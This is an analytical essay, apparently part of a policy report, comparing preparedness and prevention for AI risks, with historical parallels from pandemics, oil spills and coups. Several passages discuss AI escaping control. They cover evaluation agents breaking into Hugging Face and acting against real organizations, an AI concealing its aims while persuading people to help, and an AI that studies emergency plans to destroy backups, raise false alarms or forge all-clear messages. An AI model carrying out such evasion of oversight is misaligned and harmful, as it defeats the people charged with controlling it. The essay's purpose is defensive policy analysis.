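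She distinguishes mitigation, which slows an epidemic so that hospitals can keep up, from suppression, which reverses its growth. If each patient infects 2.5 others, halving transmission lowers that number to 1.25, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly. Cutting transmission by two-thirds lowers it to 0.83, and the outbreak shrinks. One way to cut transmission that much is to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. Hallett pointed out when she presented the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* that Britain had no system for doing this that could be expanded quickly.

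The planners had reasons for their approach. Influenza spreads so quickly that contact tracers struggle to keep up, and Hallett accepts that it was and still is the biggest predictable threat of its kind. Suppression can also be very expensive, as the lockdowns were. But some places did keep Covid-19 out. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025) compared 36 island countries and found fewer excess deaths where the strictest border controls lasted longer. Low case numbers may partly explain the longer controls, since an island with few cases had more to gain from staying closed.

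Hallett's criticism isn't an argument against preparedness itself. If the triggering event is the arrival of the virus, a tracing system counts as preparedness, and Britain's mistake was to prepare only for the late stages of an outbreak. A government could easily repeat this mistake with AI by planning in detail how hospitals would get through a week without power, but not who could cut off the AI agent in the first hour.

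### Plans that nobody could carry out

Britain could probably have built a tracing system, but Lee Clarke's "fantasy documents" are plans for things that nobody knows how to do. In *Mission Improbable*, he argues that planners make such tasks look manageable by comparing them with familiar ones. American civil defense officials of the 1970s and 1980s planned to move roughly 150 million people out of likely target areas before a nuclear war, and cited hurricane evacuations as evidence that the plan would work. But people who flee a hurricane can return to an undamaged place, or at least to a country that can help them rebuild.

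Oil companies did something similar with spills. Alyeska, the consortium that runs the Trans-Alaska pipeline, had an approved plan for a 200,000-barrel spill, with equipment on the scene in about five hours. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and lost around 260,000 barrels. Alyeska's response barge was out of service and took about 14 hours to arrive. Clarke argues that a faster barge wouldn't have changed much. Crews had cleaned up plenty of small spills, but they rarely recovered more than 10% to 15% of the oil from a large one.

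Two decades later, BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live there, and named as an adviser a wildlife expert who had been dead for four years. Regulators had approved the plan before the *Deepwater Horizon* well blew out in 2010.

Small plans can be fantasies too. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in 2018, Florida required every classroom to have a sign marking a "hard corner", the spot hardest to see from outside. The anthropologist Courtney Canter visited a classroom where one wall is almost all windows. "There ain't nowhere to hide in a room like this," the teacher told her. The law also increased lockdown drills to one a month, and another teacher admitted she sometimes keeps teaching through them.

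None of this shows that every plan is a fantasy. Clarke's argument suggests judging a plan by whether anyone has done what it calls for at anything like the planned scale. OpenAI has paused a large training run, so an AI plan that relies on doing so again has some experience behind it. But nobody has ever tracked down every copy of a capable model that was spreading across rented computers, so a plan that depends on doing so deserves the suspicion Clarke had of Alyeska's plan.

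Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster raise a different objection, which would apply even to plans that work. In *Politics of Catastrophe* (2011) and later work on British counterterrorism exercises, they argue that rehearsing the "next terrorist attack" teaches people to accept it as fate and pushes aside political argument about why it might happen. *The myth of preparedness* gives the example of an exercise in which an invented BBC broadcast blamed the attack on the architects who designed the buildings.

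A government can rehearse its response to an attack and argue about the causes of attacks at the same time. Britain's counterterrorism strategy has four parts, including "Prepare" and "Prevent", which tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. "Prevent" has many critics, which suggests that the argument about causes is still going on.

### When preparing creates the danger

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's main biodefense laboratory. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the only deadly anthrax attack in American history came from the country's own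 biodefense program.

The government responded with much more biodefense. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office told Congress that the number of American laboratories with the highest level of containment had grown from five before 2001 to 15, including some still planned or under construction. It also said that no agency was tracking the overall risk. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of a serious accident or theft in a year (a figure invented for illustration), going from five to 15 raises the yearly chance of at least one from about 1% to about 3%. Hallett lists the growing number of biological laboratories among the reasons to expect more outbreaks.

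Some preparedness research is dangerous by design. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for in wild viruses. Critics said the experiments had created the kind of virus people feared, and that officials could do little with a list of mutations.

The case for ordinary vaccine research is strong, and defenders of this work can point out that making a vaccine requires handling the germ. But a riskier experiment is dangerous from the moment it begins, and it helps only if someone uses the results.

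AI now has its own version of the problem. The Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation, and agents in one of AISI's routine tests acted against real people and organizations. Strictly speaking, testing a model before release is prevention, so this criticism applies to both approaches. However, a developer can often learn what it needs from agents that have no route to the internet, whereas a vaccine researcher can't remove the danger from live anthrax and still study it. This advantage depends on the isolation holding, and in the summer of 2026 it repeatedly failed.

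### Whether preparing weakens the will to prevent

Climate campaigners long avoided talking about adaptation, such as building sea walls, because they feared it would make people stop caring about emissions. In 1992 Al Gore called adaptation "a kind of laziness". By 2008 he had changed his mind, partly because poor countries needed help with damage that was already coming.

Researchers have since tested the fear, and most of the experiments don't support it. Amanda Carrico and colleagues (2015) had Americans read about adaptation and found no drop in their support for cutting emissions. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) told some of their 3,000 American and English participants about geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to offset warming. Those participants didn't become complacent and were less politically divided about the evidence for climate change. In an experiment with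 real money, Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) found that Germans who had learned about one form of geoengineering, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, spent more on offsetting their emissions than those who hadn't. Hearing that scientists are considering something so drastic may have convinced them that the problem was serious.

There are exceptions. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that learning about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air made some people feel less threatened by climate change, which slightly lowered their support for cutting emissions. A remedy that sounds complete may be more likely to have this effect than one that only limits the damage, such as emergency generators in the case of AI.

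In an economic game that Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline described in 2022, groups had to avert a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group, the policymaker, chose whether to use geoengineering, and the others chose how much to contribute to prevention. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers often didn't use it because they expected the others to stop contributing, and this left everyone worse off.

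These results apply only partly to AI. They are decent evidence that telling the public about emergency plans won't make people indifferent to the danger, but much weaker evidence about the few companies and officials who make most of the decisions and may have a financial stake in the outcome. A developer that wants to avoid regulation can argue that society should adapt instead, even if it isn't complacent about the danger. Some independent researchers, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, already argue for resilience in place of restrictions. A half-hour experiment also doesn't capture a budget fight, in which a ministry that has just paid for stockpiles may have nothing left for inspectors.

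Still, governments don't always have to choose between preparedness and prevention. The Florida law that introduced the monthly drills also raised the minimum age for buying a gun from 18 to 21 and added a three-day waiting period. It passed within about three weeks of the shooting, although the state's gun laws had stayed in place after many earlier shootings.

### Slow harm and who caused it

Many serious harms, such as the gradual loss of human influence, have no moment at which an emergency plan would start. Lakoff made this point about Hurricane Katrina. Planners asked how to evacuate New Orleans and restore its services, but they did not see the poverty that left many residents without a car or savings as part of the emergency.

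COVID-19 showed how artificial that division is. Hallett found that Britain entered the pandemic with widening health inequalities, high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and hospitals already close to full. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if every country's average body-mass index had been as low as in the leanest quarter of countries, deaths per infection might have been 11% lower worldwide. No preparedness exercise would have revealed high body mass as a gap to fix before the next pandemic, yet it may have mattered more than many of the gaps that exercises do reveal.

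Officials are most likely to miss AI harms that grow a little every year, such as people's emotional dependence on chatbots. A fixed baseline helps them notice such harms, but only the ones they have thought to measure.

Preparedness also tends to direct attention to potential victims and away from whoever created the danger. Antipode's essay on civil defense describes how President Trump blamed neighbors and classmates after the Parkland shooting for not reporting the gunman, which made the killings look like a failure of vigilance and left out their deeper causes. The essay also discusses a 1957 Canadian film that taught Toronto residents how to evacuate. Its model family is white and middle-class and ends up picnicking on its hosts' lawn. The film offers little to people who have no car or whom the hosts might not welcome.

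If hospitals and water companies have to defend themselves against AI attacks, their patients and customers pay for it, while developers keep the profits from the models. This is a fair complaint, but governments know how to shift such costs. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress taxed each barrel of oil a few cents to build up a cleanup fund and made tanker owners switch to double hulls, which make a spill less likely. A levy on frontier training runs could similarly pay for hospital backups, but it would take a new law, which developers would presumably fight.

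### What defenders say it adds

Most defenders of preparedness would accept much of this. They argue that preparedness lets people act while they still disagree. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts from five assumptions, including that AI could rapidly speed up its own development and that developers may be unable to control their agents' goals. The paper doesn't try to estimate how likely these are. It argues that a government needs only to find them plausible, because scientists may not agree about the danger until an emergency is very close.

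Under the preparedness proposals, officials would regularly interview employees at AI companies, staff a hotline with people who can recognize an AI emergency, and run drills. These measures are cheap enough that even someone who thinks the danger is remote could accept them. But the plausibility of a danger can't by itself justify anything as costly or risky as the smallpox vaccinations.

Preparedness can also be politically feasible when regulation isn't. The federal government told its agencies to add AI to their incident response plans a few months before it ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it later published the guidance on control incidents. Part of the reason is surely that neither the plans nor the guidance forces developers to do anything. Wasil and colleagues also want the government to place inspectors inside AI companies, as it does at nuclear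 power plants. That would require either the companies' consent or a law, and a bill to mandate it would meet much the same opposition as any other regulation.

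## Which AI risks suit preparedness and which suit prevention

Prevention, such as inspectors at AI companies, and preparedness, such as generators in hospitals, protect against different disasters. A government with limited money has to decide how much to spend on each, and the right balance for a given risk depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

**Can society recover?** If it can't, plans for the aftermath are of little use and prevention comes first.

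Preparedness suits a risk better if there is a recognizable event and enough time to act after it. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Robert Kennedy's view that the American government would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. The paper predicts that AI will make technology advance about ten times faster, which would shorten a 13-day crisis to about 31 hours, while people go on thinking and holding meetings at the usual speed.

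Prevention is easier when only a few actors can cause a harm, because a regulator can inspect five developers but not five million people with a downloaded model. When many people can cause a harm, defenses have to work no matter who attacks.

Preparedness suits a risk better when the institutions that respond will still work and people will still control them. Police can still help if they lose their radios, but they make things worse if they take orders from the attacker.

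Preparedness better suits risks for which the defense can be tested beforehand, as a hospital tests its generators. No government can safely rehearse against an AI that is much more capable than its own staff.

The table applies these questions to six risks. The triggering event for the cyberattack is the failure of a vital system, and for the biological attack it is the release of a pathogen. For a contained control incident, it is an agent's first breach of its operator's limits. For a wider loss of control, it is the spread of AI systems beyond any one operator's reach, and for a seizure of power it is the group's first open use of force or unlawful orders.

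| Risk | Can society recover? | Clear event and time to act? | Who could cause it? | Responders working and under human control? | Can anyone test the defense? | What to put first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided cyberattack on vital systems | Usually | Yes | Many people | Mostly | Yes | Hardening and preparedness |
| AI-aided biological attack | Usually, after many deaths | Yes, but perhaps weeks late | Few now, probably more later | Yes, but overloaded | Partly | Both |
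| Contained control incident | Yes | Yes, if someone is watching | A few developers, and some of their customers | Yes | Yes | Both, mainly at the developer |
| Loss of control across many systems | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | A few developers at first | Perhaps not | Only in part | Prevention |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Perhaps not for decades | Yes, but with little time | Very few people | Some may obey the group | Hardly | Prevention |
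| Gradual loss of human influence | Less easily each year | No | Nearly everyone, without meaning to | Working, but less and less under human control | In single institutions | Continuous limits and measurement |

The answers don't count equally. If recovery is impossible, that can outweigh several encouraging answers. The answers also change. For example, releasing a model's weights may let many people cause a harm that only a few organizations could cause before.

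### Cyberattacks and contained incidents

Preparedness suits a cyberattack on a power grid well because everyone notices a blackout and crews can practice ending one. Prevention also helps. Models that refuse harmful requests and checks on customers stop some attackers, and a restricted release gives utilities a few months to fix flaws. But once a free model has the same abilities, only utilities and the police can still prevent an attack.

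People disagree mainly about how many places attackers could hit at once. After a storm, power companies borrow crews from their neighbors. Suppose a region needs 1,000 workers to restore power in a week and has 400 of its own. If its neighbors have also lost power and can't lend the other 600, the work takes two and a half weeks, longer than most hospitals can run on stored fuel. Someone who expects simultaneous attacks on many regions therefore has more reason to restrict AI models than someone who expects isolated attacks.

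Dependence on a few AI companies could also cause many businesses' systems to fail at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses build into their own software. A fault or break-in at one of the three could disrupt thousands of companies. The same concentration makes prevention easier, because a regulator can cover most of that use by regulating only three companies.

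Contained control incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face or the Medicare breach, are the easiest of the six risks to manage. Developers can prevent many of them by isolating their test agents and can prepare to stop the rest quickly. Informed people disagree about whether these incidents are ordinary security failures or early versions of something much worse.

In the first hour of an incident, nobody knows whether it will stay contained. Suppose 1 in 200 incidents would spread and cause $10 billion in damage without a one-day pause, and the pause always prevents this and costs $1 million. The expected damage without a pause is $50 million per incident, so it is worth pausing every time, even though 199 of 200 pauses will prove unnecessary. But the developer pays for the pause while other people suffer most of the damage, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely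 to the developer.

### Why a biological attack needs both

RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk examined whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarizes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

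But the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. So humanity would very likely survive most biological attacks but might not survive the worst ones, which is a strong reason to invest in prevention.

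Prevention can limit access to the means of biological attack but can't eliminate it. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. But scientific papers remain public, downloaded models remain on private computers, and some trained biologists need no help from AI. Dangerous germs also emerge naturally, so money spent on surveillance and vaccines is useful even if no attack occurs.

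Slowing an outbreak means fewer people are infected before a vaccine is ready. Suppose a vaccine takes 14 weeks, roughly the 100 days that some international health bodies have set as a goal, and officials detect the outbreak at 100 cases. If cases double every week, there will be about 1.6 million by the time the vaccine is ready. If masks, testing and isolation stretch the doubling time to two weeks, there will be about 12,800. But an attacker could release the germ in many cities at once, and the outbreak would then start with many more cases.

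Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor halting frontier AI. Vermeer opposes a halt and recommends better pandemic surveillance as one of the surest ways to lower extinction risk from any cause. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett and Scher's doubt is a reason to restrict dangerous models in addition to building defenses, and surveillance such as wastewater testing is just as useful if they are right.

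### Loss of control across many systems

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted that objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, both persuaded people to help it and hid what it was doing, and kept operating after human society collapsed. The team also thought that none of the scenarios it studied could happen by accident.

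If that is right, defenders need to deny an AI only one of the four. In the study's climate scenario, for example, the AI secretly gets factories to make a few hundred million tons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. Production on that scale would take a long time and many workers, and international monitoring might detect it. The plan would be even harder to carry out if chemical plants could not be run remotely.

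In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objects that an AI could take control without killing nearly that many people. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once in control, an AI could take as much time as it wanted to do anything else.

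This objection is right that humanity could survive and society still never recover, so a study of extinction can't show that society would recover from a loss of control. The comparison is loose, because the Dutch were already losing to an invading army when the bombs fell. But foreign armies also freed the Netherlands five years later, and there would be no outside force to do that after a worldwide loss of control.

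Prevention could include an Off Switch, Barnett and Scher's term for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development whenever governments decide to. Governments would build it in advance, like a stockpile, but it counts as prevention because its main purpose is to stop dangerous systems from being created. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

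Vermeer argues that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits, and that people do care about them. This argument is stronger against a complete ban on AI than against a treaty that allows current uses to continue, though even such a treaty would delay future medicines. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely a loss of control is, and informed people disagree widely about that.

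An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that all efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is true of resilience that helps only survivors, but a power station that an AI can't operate might help keep an incident from becoming unrecoverable. Prevention should come first for this risk, but governments shouldn't neglect physical controls because they might fail, since they offer a fairly cheap second chance if prevention fails.

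### An adversary that has read the plan

Unlike an earthquake, a capable AI or a human attacker may study the emergency plan and adapt to it. Either could destroy the backups first, set off small false alarms until officials stop responding, or forge the message that tells crews the emergency is over.

Suppose a grid company has a main control center and a backup, and can fully protect only one of them. Losing the main center would do 3 units of damage, and losing the backup would do 1. An earthquake is equally likely to strike either, so the company should protect the main center, which leaves an expected damage of 0.5 units. An adversary who knows this will attack the backup every time and do 1 unit of damage.

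The company can do better by choosing at random which center to protect, with a 3/4 chance of choosing the main one. An attack on the main center then causes an average loss of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and an attack on the backup causes an average loss of 1 × 3/4 = 0.75, so knowing the odds doesn't help the adversary. But the loss is still higher than the 0.5 from an earthquake, and it goes back up to at least 1 if the adversary can see where the guards are on the day, which an AI inside the company's network might well be able to do.

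Secrecy is also hard to keep because an AI may have learned published plans from its training data. The safest measures are therefore those that work even if the adversary knows all about them, such as a valve that only a person standing next to it can turn. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* builds on a RAND proposal to base security on physical and mathematical limits that not even a superintelligence could get around. The aim is to leave an AI only methods that might fail or expose it, such as persuading people. A persuasive AI might still convince someone to turn the valve.

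Exercises should therefore include opponents who have read the plan and try to defeat it. Players in RAND's political games of the 1950s acted for rival governments, but it's easy to leave opponents out because a plan looks better when no one challenges it.

### When a small group seizes power

A small group could use AI to seize a country even if humans never lost control of the AI. The group might be officials, officers or executives with authority over the systems that run an army, the police or a large part of the economy.

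Coups have depended on people who could refuse to take part. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hard-liners in Moscow failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI systems flew the drones and read the intercepted messages, a plotter would need far fewer people to cooperate. This is the strongest reason to think AI makes coups more dangerous, though armed forces would first have to hand over a lot of work to systems that follow orders without question.

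A coup may leave little time to respond once it is under way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of September 11, 1973, as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier, but he could do little once the military had turned against him. The paper suggests that an AI might one day organize something similar remotely, with few warning signs.

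Chile also shows that a country can recover from dictatorship, since it returned to elected government in 1990 after Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that concentrated power isn't necessarily permanent, so anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain why attempts to correct it would fail. They might fail because a ruler with loyal AI systems would depend less on officials, soldiers and workers, who have often brought down rulers by withdrawing their support.

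Prevention mostly means ensuring that no one person can secretly command powerful AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends independent review and audit logs for high-risk uses such as military decision support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before anyone knows who will end up with the most power.

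Preparedness can help somewhat. Courts and legislatures can agree in advance how to communicate if someone cuts their networks, and officers can learn which orders are illegal. But emergency powers are risky here. A president who can order every AI company to shut down could stop the systems that opponents use while keeping the government's own running, so the power should require approval from more than one institution and expire quickly.

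People disagree about whether concentrating control over AI makes the world safer. One national project might be easier to secure than many companies, and it could keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher rate the misuse risk of an American national project as low but its risk of harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as high. They rate the lock-in risk as medium even under the halt they prefer. Wide access to AI makes a coup harder but a biological attack easier, so no policy can minimize both risks.

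A small group that used AI to seize power might also lose control of the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI systems they used to take power, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If so, preventing human coups also removes one route to an AI takeover.

### Losing influence without an emergency

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without a coup or a rogue AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI does more of the work, those institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Competition can also push managers to hand decisions to AI even if they would prefer not to, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may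 lose to a faster rival.

Changes in one area reinforce changes in others. If AI companies earn most of a country's income, they will have more influence over its laws, and those laws may favor further automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could eventually become irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon at RAND have tried to model part of the process mathematically. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes three ways AI could erode people's ability to make decisions together. AI can replace people in a decision, in effect become a voting member of the group, or choose which options people see.

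A minority of AI votes can matter a lot. Suppose three of the nine votes on a board belong to AI systems that always vote the same way, and a proposal needs five votes to pass. The AI systems' side wins whenever at least two of the six people vote with them. If each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, that happens 57 times in 64, so the AI systems' side wins 89% of the time with a third of the votes. An AI without a vote can have even more influence if it cuts 100 job applicants to five before any person sees the list.

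Emergency planning is poorly suited to gradual disempowerment because there may be no event to trigger a response. Tests before release are also poorly suited to it, because each model may pass and each decision to hand over a task may be sensible, but thousands of such decisions can still leave nobody in charge. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classes gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, for which it recommends circuit breakers, but these also need a triggering event.

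A city could let an AI system decide housing applications for two years, after which people would take the decisions back unless a public vote renewed the arrangement. This works only if the staff still know how to do the job, so the city might have them handle one application in ten without AI.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. If the override rate falls, people may be giving up or the AI may be getting better. A manager can tell the difference by slipping known mistakes into the recommendations and counting how many the staff catch. Airports already test security screeners similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess what each new model might do to human decision-making.

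Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human influence, and studying how to keep whole systems of institutions aligned with human interests. The first three resemble rules democracies already use against the slow accumulation of power, such as term limits and competition law. Such rules apply before any emergency, and legislators can tighten them if measurements show human influence declining.

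Skeptics can reply that people could ask well-behaved AI systems to help them notice and reverse the trend. That might work for a while, but Boudreaux answers that people could lose the skills to take over again, that removing AI from thousands of decisions could be very expensive, and that AI systems with enough control would have to agree to give it back. Neither side has shown how quickly any of this would happen. Expiry dates and skills practice are small enough burdens to justify without that evidence, but a broad ban on automating decisions would need much better evidence.

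### Would a smaller disaster bring prevention?

Some people expect a "warning shot", an AI disaster that frightens governments into action but is small enough to survive. If they are right, governments can delay prevention until more people support it, and in the meantime preparedness can limit the damage.

Two historical cases offer some support. According to *The historical parallels*, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in 10,000 to 12,000 children between 1957 and 1962. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that the law the United States passed in response in 1962 required rigorous clinical trials. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica and before the worst harm occurred.

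In both cases much of the groundwork already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on a drug bill for years before thalidomide became a scandal. Only a few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, and substitutes were in development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* similarly argues that a crisis can make new policy possible, but that politicians tend to choose policies that are ready and look easy.

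The most popular comparison is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* treats it as the best precedent for AI because it led to a huge backlash without conclusively killing anyone. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI warning shots* credits the public with successfully demanding new legislation. But the research project AI Impacts points out that safety rules were already getting stricter and utilities had canceled many planned plants before the accident. The accident probably sped up a change already under way. No new American plant began construction for decades afterward, and coal supplied some of the replacement power, so the reaction also did harm.

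In many other cases, governments responded to mass deaths slowly and incompletely. After the first large chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915, chemical weapons killed about 100,000 people before countries signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925, which banned their use but not their production. COVID-19 killed millions, but governments didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left the terms for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines to later talks.

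Near misses can even make people feel safer. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on several shuttle flights that landed safely, and managers came to accept the damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the phrase to AI. These examples can't show how often warnings work, because people forget most of the disasters that didn't lead to famous laws.

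A warning may also leave the incentives to race unchanged, according to the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to a company, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster whoever wins. If a disaster would cost the company 50, its expected payoff is 95 for winning and −5 for losing. If a frightening accident then leads the company to raise its estimate of that cost to 600, the expected payoffs fall to 40 and −60. The gap is still 100, so the company has as much reason to race as before.

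The accident can even speed up the race. If the company thinks its own AI has only a 5% chance of causing the disaster, the gap grows from 102.5 to 130, because the company now sees a rival's win as more dangerous. The paper argues that a warning will help only if it leads to rules that change these payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

A warning can still make a treaty attractive, even when it gives neither company a reason to stop alone. With the same numbers, if two companies are equally likely to win, each expects 45 from racing before the accident and −10 after it. After the accident, both would prefer an enforceable agreement that nobody builds the system, which is worth 0 to each.

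The incidents of 2026 have partly tested the claim. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that warnings that AI could cause human extinction were reaching the mainstream by September. It linked this to public statements by Anthropic researchers and to AI's growing power, so the break-in at Hugging Face wasn't the only cause. *Warning shots* argues that concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and governments may act without a disaster.

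OpenAI paused some training after the break-in but released a more capable model within two months. Federal agencies published voluntary guidance, California sued, members of Congress proposed pauses and bans, and OpenAI proposed shared limits. The lawsuit could eventually change what carelessness costs a developer, but neither the guidance nor OpenAI's proposal obliges anyone to stop training a dangerous model. The incidents killed nobody, so they don't show how governments would react to a disaster with many deaths.

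In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) criticizes the hope that disasters will win easy support for AI safety: "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone." Investigators also have to understand what happened. At Three Mile Island, they could trace the accident to a stuck valve and confused operators. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) argues that nobody can yet analyze a failure inside an AI's mind in that way. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could reconstruct what the agents did but were less sure why.

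Some risks may give no useful warning. People can learn from a blackout or a contained incident before a worse one happens, but after a first successful coup the plotters could control the investigation, and a gradual loss of influence may never produce a single shocking event. Governments that hope to learn from a smaller disaster could at least write the law beforehand, as Kefauver did, and specify which kinds of incident would require a pause.
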